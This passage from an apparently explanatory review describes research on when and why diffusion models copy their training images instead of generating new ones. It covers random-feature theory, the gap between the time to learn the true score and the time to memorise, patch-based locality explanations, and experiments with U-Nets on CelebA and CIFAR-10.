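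Pixels in real images are correlated, so real images fill a smaller region and samples collapse later. Biroli and colleagues replaced the formula with a criterion based on the entropy of the noisy data. It agreed well with when a sample's nearest training image stopped changing. They could observe the collapse only with small training sets, of 200 or 2,000 images, because with more images the network could not reproduce the sharp features of the exact score. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same stages in models that generate discrete symbols.

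### Too few features to memorise

A network may be too small to represent the exact empirical score. George, Veiga and Macris (2025) tested this idea in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, using a solvable model in which a student with p random features learns the score of Gaussian data. They calculated the errors of a fully trained student when n, p and d grow in proportion.

The result depends on how many noise draws the student sees per example. With unlimited draws, the student generalises when p is much smaller than n and memorises when p is much larger, and its test error rises steeply around p = n. With one draw per example, the problem resembles ordinary regression, and the test error shows double descent, peaking at p = n. At low noise, this error also stays at least a hundred times smaller than with unlimited draws, because a single noisy version of an example hardly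 determines the pull towards that example.

George and colleagues found a similar pattern in U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it. On Fashion-MNIST, the U-Nets copied more when there were fewer training images per parameter. Networks that were large for their data also copied more when each image had more noise draws. In practice, each pass through the data uses new noise, so longer training also means more draws per image.

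### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed the same random-feature model during training. Gradient descent again learns each direction in feature space at a rate proportional to its variance, an eigenvalue of the features' covariance. When p is much larger than n, n is much larger than d, and the noise is low, the eigenvalues form three groups:

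| Number of directions | Typical eigenvalue | Effect of learning them |
|---|---|---|
| d | Proportional to p/d | Training and test loss both fall |
| n | Proportional to p/n | Training loss falls, test loss rises |
| The rest | Close to zero | None |

The d directions with large eigenvalues are enough to learn the true score, which is linear for Gaussian data. The n directions in the middle row contain the pulls towards individual training examples, and they take roughly n/d times as long to learn. Doubling n therefore doubles the time to memorise but doesn't change the time to learn the true score. The derivation relies on Gaussian equivalence and the replica method. Simulations with 100 dimensions showed the same separation.

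Bonnaire and colleagues then trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on greyscale faces from the CelebA collection, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 steps for every size of training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. These two figures imply the following windows:

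| Training images | Good samples from step | Copies from step | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 | 210,000 |
| 2,048 | 100,000 | 610,000 | 510,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1,230,000 | 1,130,000 |

Doubling the number of training images more than doubles the window between good samples and copying, because the samples become good after the same number of steps. With fewer than about 330 images, the network starts copying before its samples are good, so there is no window. Doubling the channels per layer halved the number of steps needed to reach both points, so network size did not change the number of images needed for a window over the range tested, from 1 to 16 million parameters.

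### The same law in other models

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, 2025) independently found that memorisation time is proportional to n. Their models included a U-Net with about 500 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a transformer that generates text by filling in masked characters. For CIFAR-10, they fitted the law to training sets of up to 2,048 images and predicted the memorisation time for 16,384 images to within 12%. When they stopped training on the 16,384 images at the onset of memorisation, the model generated good images without copying any from the training set.

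They also explained the law with a simple argument that applies to many kernels. At low noise, the pull towards a training example acts only in a small region around it, and that region contains 1/n of the training data. Any direction that acts only there has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/n, so kernel regression takes time at least proportional to n to learn it.

In another experiment, two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces and then generated images from the same starting noise. Before memorisation, their images were nearly identical, so both had learned general features of faces. Afterwards, each model's images moved towards its own training set.

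A model that does not copy its training data can still generate poor samples. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from random grammars of the kind described earlier. One grammar, with three levels of rules, takes about 4,096 strings to learn. With fewer strings, the models produced mostly invalid strings until they began to copy. With 16,384, the model learned the grammar well before it memorised anything. With a five-level grammar and only 1,024 strings, the model learned the lower levels but never the top two, so its new strings made sense locally but not as a whole.

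### New images from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli explain novelty by the network's architecture. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it, a property called locality. Because the weights are the same at every position, shifting the input shifts the output in the same way.

They calculated the best possible score under these two constraints. The formula resembles the exact empirical score, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how closely the patch around it matches each patch of the same size in the training images. Distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. For example, suppose the training set contains one black image and one white one, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. The exact empirical score can produce only those two images. The local version can produce any black-and-white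 pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the image.

The formula also predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained convolutional network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. For networks with residual connections, the median r² (the share of variance explained) was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the patch size, which shrinks during generation to less than about five pixels. At that stage, distant parts of a garment develop independently, and both the formula and the networks sometimes produced trousers with three legs.

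*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* likewise imitates trained networks by combining denoisers that each work on a patch. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends this explanation to discrete symbols and predicts that the explanation will fail when the training set is small and either the patches or the symbol set is large.

### What separates the two explanations

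Architecture alone cannot explain why a network first produces new images and later reproduces its training images, because the architecture does not change during training. A network restricted to small patches should keep producing mosaics however long it trains. Architecture also does not explain why the time of this change grows in proportion to n. Random-feature networks also learn the true score before they memorise, even though they have neither locality nor translation symmetry.

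Training time predicts when copying begins but not what the new images look like, which the patch formula can predict, at least for purely convolutional networks. Kamb and Ganguli also tested the formula on a U-Net with attention, which can relate distant parts of an image. Its median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact empirical score. The network's images were often more coherent than the formula's mosaics, so strict locality is not necessary for novelty.

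The two explanations may describe the same process. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that locality comes from the statistics of images. If so, many kinds of network could learn a local score first and the pulls towards whole training images much later. One test would be to apply the patch formula to the two separate sets of faces used in the experiment. If the formula correctly describes what networks learn before memorisation, it should also produce nearly identical faces from both sets.

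### Larger networks and larger data sets

In 2026 Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They confirmed that memorisation time is proportional to n. Larger networks, smaller batches and higher learning rates all made copying begin sooner, but they also produced better images before that point. Image quality got better, then worse, then better again, whether they compared the generated images with the training set or with the test set. They could not explain this pattern, which did not occur in similar experiments on ImageNet.

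In conflict with the earlier work, Marion and Wu found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation, which suggests that memorisation depends on the number of passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorisation time still grew in proportion to n when every step used the whole training set, and concluded that repetition was not the cause. Favero and colleagues saw almost no effect of batch size in small networks. The disagreement may come from the optimiser or the range of batch sizes, which was only 16 to 128 in Marion and Wu's experiments. An engineer who wants to stop training before memorisation needs to know whether to count steps or passes.

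Marion and Wu think large-scale training avoids memorisation largely because memorising would take unreasonably long. At the rate measured on CelebA, memorisation with two billion images would take 600 billion training steps. But none of these experiments used more than 32,768 images, and Bonnaire and colleagues cite evidence that the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduce some of their training data.

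Such copies could arise because some images occur more often than others in the training set. Favero and colleagues' argument implies that an image that occurs 1,000 times has 1,000 times the usual weight, so a network should memorise it about 1,000 times sooner. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained on random grammars. On average, the models reproduced common training elements earlier than rare ones. They also memorised fragments, especially those from the most frequent rules, before they copied any complete string, so a test for complete copies alone would miss this early stage.
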